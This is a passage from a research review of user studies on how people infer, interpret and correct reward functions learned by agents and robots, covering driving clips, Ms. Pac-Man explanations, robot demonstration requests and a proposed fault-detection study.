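People can also learn about a reward by watching an agent that maximises it, but some situations reveal much more than others. A cautious self-driving car and an aggressive one behave the same on an empty road but differently when merging beside another car. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, wrote a program that chooses the most informative situations to show people.

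The simulated car's reward was a weighted sum of five features, such as closeness to another car and the amount of turning. The program assumes that viewers work out the weights θ from the clips they see:

P(θ | clips) ∝ P(θ) × P(clip 1 | θ) × P(clip 2 | θ) × …

It then picks clips one at a time to make the correct weights as probable as possible. A perfect reasoner would reject any weights for which the car's route wasn't exactly optimal, so a single clip was enough to identify the reward. People can't judge routes that precisely, so Huang and colleagues also modelled viewers who reject a set of weights only if its best route looks clearly different from the one in the clip.

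The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the clips, participants saw six new traffic situations and predicted which of four routes the car would take. They also rated their confidence, which counted for them if they were right and against them if they were wrong.

Clips chosen for a viewer who can't distinguish similar routes led to better scores than the single clip chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but not significantly better scores than clips of randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23). The number of clips shown had almost no correlation with the score (0.03).

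Covering every driving strategy mattered much more. Participants who saw the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on the merge-behind test than people who had seen no merging at all. When the program also made sure to include every driving strategy, its clips finally beat the random ones (p = 0.049). That result is weak because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for them.

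Anyone judging a reward from rollouts could make the same mistake. Recordings in which the agent behaves well could make people more confident and less accurate about situations the recordings don't cover. But Huang and colleagues' participants only had to learn how the car drives, not judge whether it was driving as it should.

People can also predict behaviour from a written reward. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared reward functions with goals, which describe the desired end state. Participants without AI expertise wrote both kinds of objective and judged whether a given sequence of actions could be the best one under a given objective. They were about equally good at using and interpreting both, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. Participants still strongly preferred goals.

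This suggests that non-experts can work with rewards when the interface is good. But the tasks were simple and predictable, and each reward was a set of numbers attached to named facts and actions, unlike the numbers from a reward network.

### Naming the goal from an explanation

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests that have a correct answer, such as asking people to predict an agent's next action or name its goal. Predicting single actions is a more limited test than naming the goal, because an agent may take thousands of actions and its overall purpose can be hard to see from any one of them.

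Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with 100 people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost 0.5 for every step it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to lose a life quickly.

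Each participant saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose one of the four goals. They answered four questions for each type of explanation. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Accuracy | How easy it was | How well they felt they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
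| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the videos worked for all four goals. The expected rewards did well only for losing a life, with 50.5% accuracy, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the sign alone. The sign would be unreliable for a reward learned from comparisons of equally long clips, because adding a constant to every reward can change the sign without changing how well the rewards fit the comparisons.

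Participants shown saliency maps did slightly worse than chance, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that participants expected the network to use the same features a person would use for that goal. Someone inspecting a reward network's saliency map might make the same assumption.

People's ratings of their understanding and confidence were a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt they understood the descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, but their answers using the descriptions were little better than guesses. They were right 28.6% of the time when they felt unconfident and 20.8% when they felt very confident. Studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped could therefore be badly misleading.

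The closest thing to a faulty reward in this study was the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Even with videos, participants identified that goal in only 45 of 100 answers, and in another 49 they thought the agent was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. With saliency maps, the most common answer was that it was eating dots. Participants also chose from four options that included the correct one, and an inspector wouldn't have such a list.

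Towers and colleagues tested explanations of agents rather than of reward functions, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly. Some participants also found the instructions or explanations confusing. A plot of the reward itself might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

### Correcting a reward with new demonstrations

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about correcting learned rewards. It addresses a problem that arises when people demonstrate a task with several goals at once. For example, a person carrying a mug may concentrate on keeping it upright and pay no attention to its distance from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter to the person or whether they neglected it.

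The researchers represented this with a separate attention level β for each feature. The probability of a demonstration τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

where φ is a feature's total along the demonstration and θ is its weight in the reward. If β is zero for the laptop feature, the demonstrations fit any value of θ for that feature equally well, so they say nothing about how much the person cares about it.

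The program treats wide variation in a feature's values across demonstrations as evidence that the person ignored that feature. However, a variance that is high for one feature may be normal for another, so the program first simulates demonstrators who either optimise or ignore each feature and records the variances they produce. Suppose the observed variance in distance from the laptop is six times more likely if the person ignored this feature than if they optimised it. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person ignored it is 6/7, or about 86%.

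High variance is also normal for irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, so in simulations a language model first removed features that a typical person wouldn't care about. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

Twelve people tested this type of request on a Franka robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them all four goals: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop, and away from people. Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first performed a rollout of its current learned reward. In the third, it said which feature it was uncertain about.

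In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a reward that neglected the distance to people and three for one that neglected the laptop. The researchers combined these with the original demonstrations and learned a new reward. They took the 20 test trajectories that this reward ranked highest and calculated their average true reward, as a fraction of the range across all test trajectories. The first row of the table shows how much this figure changed.

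| | No guidance | Rollout | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the sentence naming the feature led to an improvement, and its advantage over the other two conditions was significant (p < 0.001). The improvement was small, about 2% of the range. Differences in workload, time and preference were not significant. People who preferred the rollout liked having a concrete path to repair, while those who preferred the sentence liked knowing what to focus on.

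### What the sentence changed

The advantage came almost entirely from how the program used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program assumed that the new demonstrations were mainly about that feature and the original ones were about the other features, and weighted them accordingly. In the other two conditions, it treated all demonstrations alike.

Without this weighting, demonstrations given after the sentence changed the reward by −0.017, almost the same as with no guidance. When every condition used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant, although the named-feature condition still did best. Twelve people may be too few to detect a modest difference.

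The researchers argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has told people what to focus on. This is reasonable, since nearly all participants said they had emphasised the named feature. But the study gives little evidence that the robot's sentence alone made people's demonstrations more informative.

The recorded movements also gave mixed results. Average distances from the laptop and from people were nearly the same in all conditions. After the sentence, participants controlled the other features less carefully, as one would expect if they were concentrating on the named one. They also varied much more on the named feature. Naming it didn't tell them what the robot had got wrong about it. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop, while others stayed as far away as possible.

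Other aspects of the design also limit what the result shows. The sentence always named the right feature. The reward was a weighted sum of four known features, so whatever the robot had failed to learn already had a name. Because participants knew all the goals and heard that the robot was "bad at this task", the study measured how well people correct a reward but not whether they can detect that it needs correcting.

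### Correcting a reward by answering questions

Merker and colleagues tested a less demanding form of feedback in their later study, *Asking Smarter Questions*. Twelve people compared pairs of simulated robot trajectories, answering ten questions for each neglected feature. The researchers varied whether the program kept or discarded what it had inferred about the neglected feature from the demonstrations, and whether it named that feature before the questions or gave no explanation.

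Discarding the misleading information and naming the feature each improved the learned reward, and doing both worked better than either alone. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But participants didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer having an explanation.

In this method too, the explanation affects how the program interprets people's answers. After the program names a feature, it treats each answer as evidence about that feature alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this change in interpretation rather than from better answers.

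The same assumption caused problems in simulations with one neglected feature. Naming it helped at first, but after more questions the learned reward got worse. The answers showed how the simulated person felt about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. One real participant also said they weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

The simulations also showed that when the program flags the wrong feature, it discards correct information about a feature the person had demonstrated well. The reward then starts out worse, until enough answers replace the lost information. The study with people did not test this, because the program always named the right feature.

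### Noticing that a reward is wrong

A few studies come close to testing whether people notice faults. Greydanus and colleagues' hint-pixel experiment, described in the section on saliency maps, planted a shortcut in the agents' policies rather than in a reward. The maps helped students identify the more robust agent, but 13 of the 31 didn't choose correctly. The students also had two agents to compare, while someone inspecting a learned reward may have only one network.

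Towers and colleagues describe two similar studies with agents trained on different rewards. In one, people chose the better of two agents. In the other, they picked the two things in the game that mattered most to an agent. In both studies, people had poor accuracy but high confidence.

The user study from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* tested diagnosis rather than detection, because its 70 participants already knew that the agent had failed.

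*Robots That Know What to Ask* offers a little evidence on whether people can find faults in a reward by watching the robot's behavior. In the rollout condition, participants watched the robot follow its faulty learned reward and had to work out what it didn't understand. They often misidentified the neglected feature, although they knew all four goals and had heard that the robot was bad at the task. They saw only one rollout for each fault, and several from different starting positions might have made the problem clearer.

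A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that planted an error in a learned reward and asked people to find it. Such a study would be straightforward to run. Researchers could mix sound rewards with ones that have known faults, such as the fault that made the Reacher arm spin. For each reward, participants would see a plot, a saliency map, a decision tree or some rollouts, and decide whether the reward was safe to use. They would not be given a list of possible faults.

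A study of reward explanations would have to report false alarms, because a reader who rejects every reward will catch every fault. Suppose people review ten faulty rewards and ten sound ones. With one type of explanation, they reject eight of the faulty rewards and seven of the sound ones. With another, they reject six faulty rewards and one sound one. They catch fewer faults with the second type, but six of their seven rejections are correct, compared with eight of 15 with the first. Some of the sound rewards should also include potential shaping, since people could easily mistake the unusual values it produces for an error.
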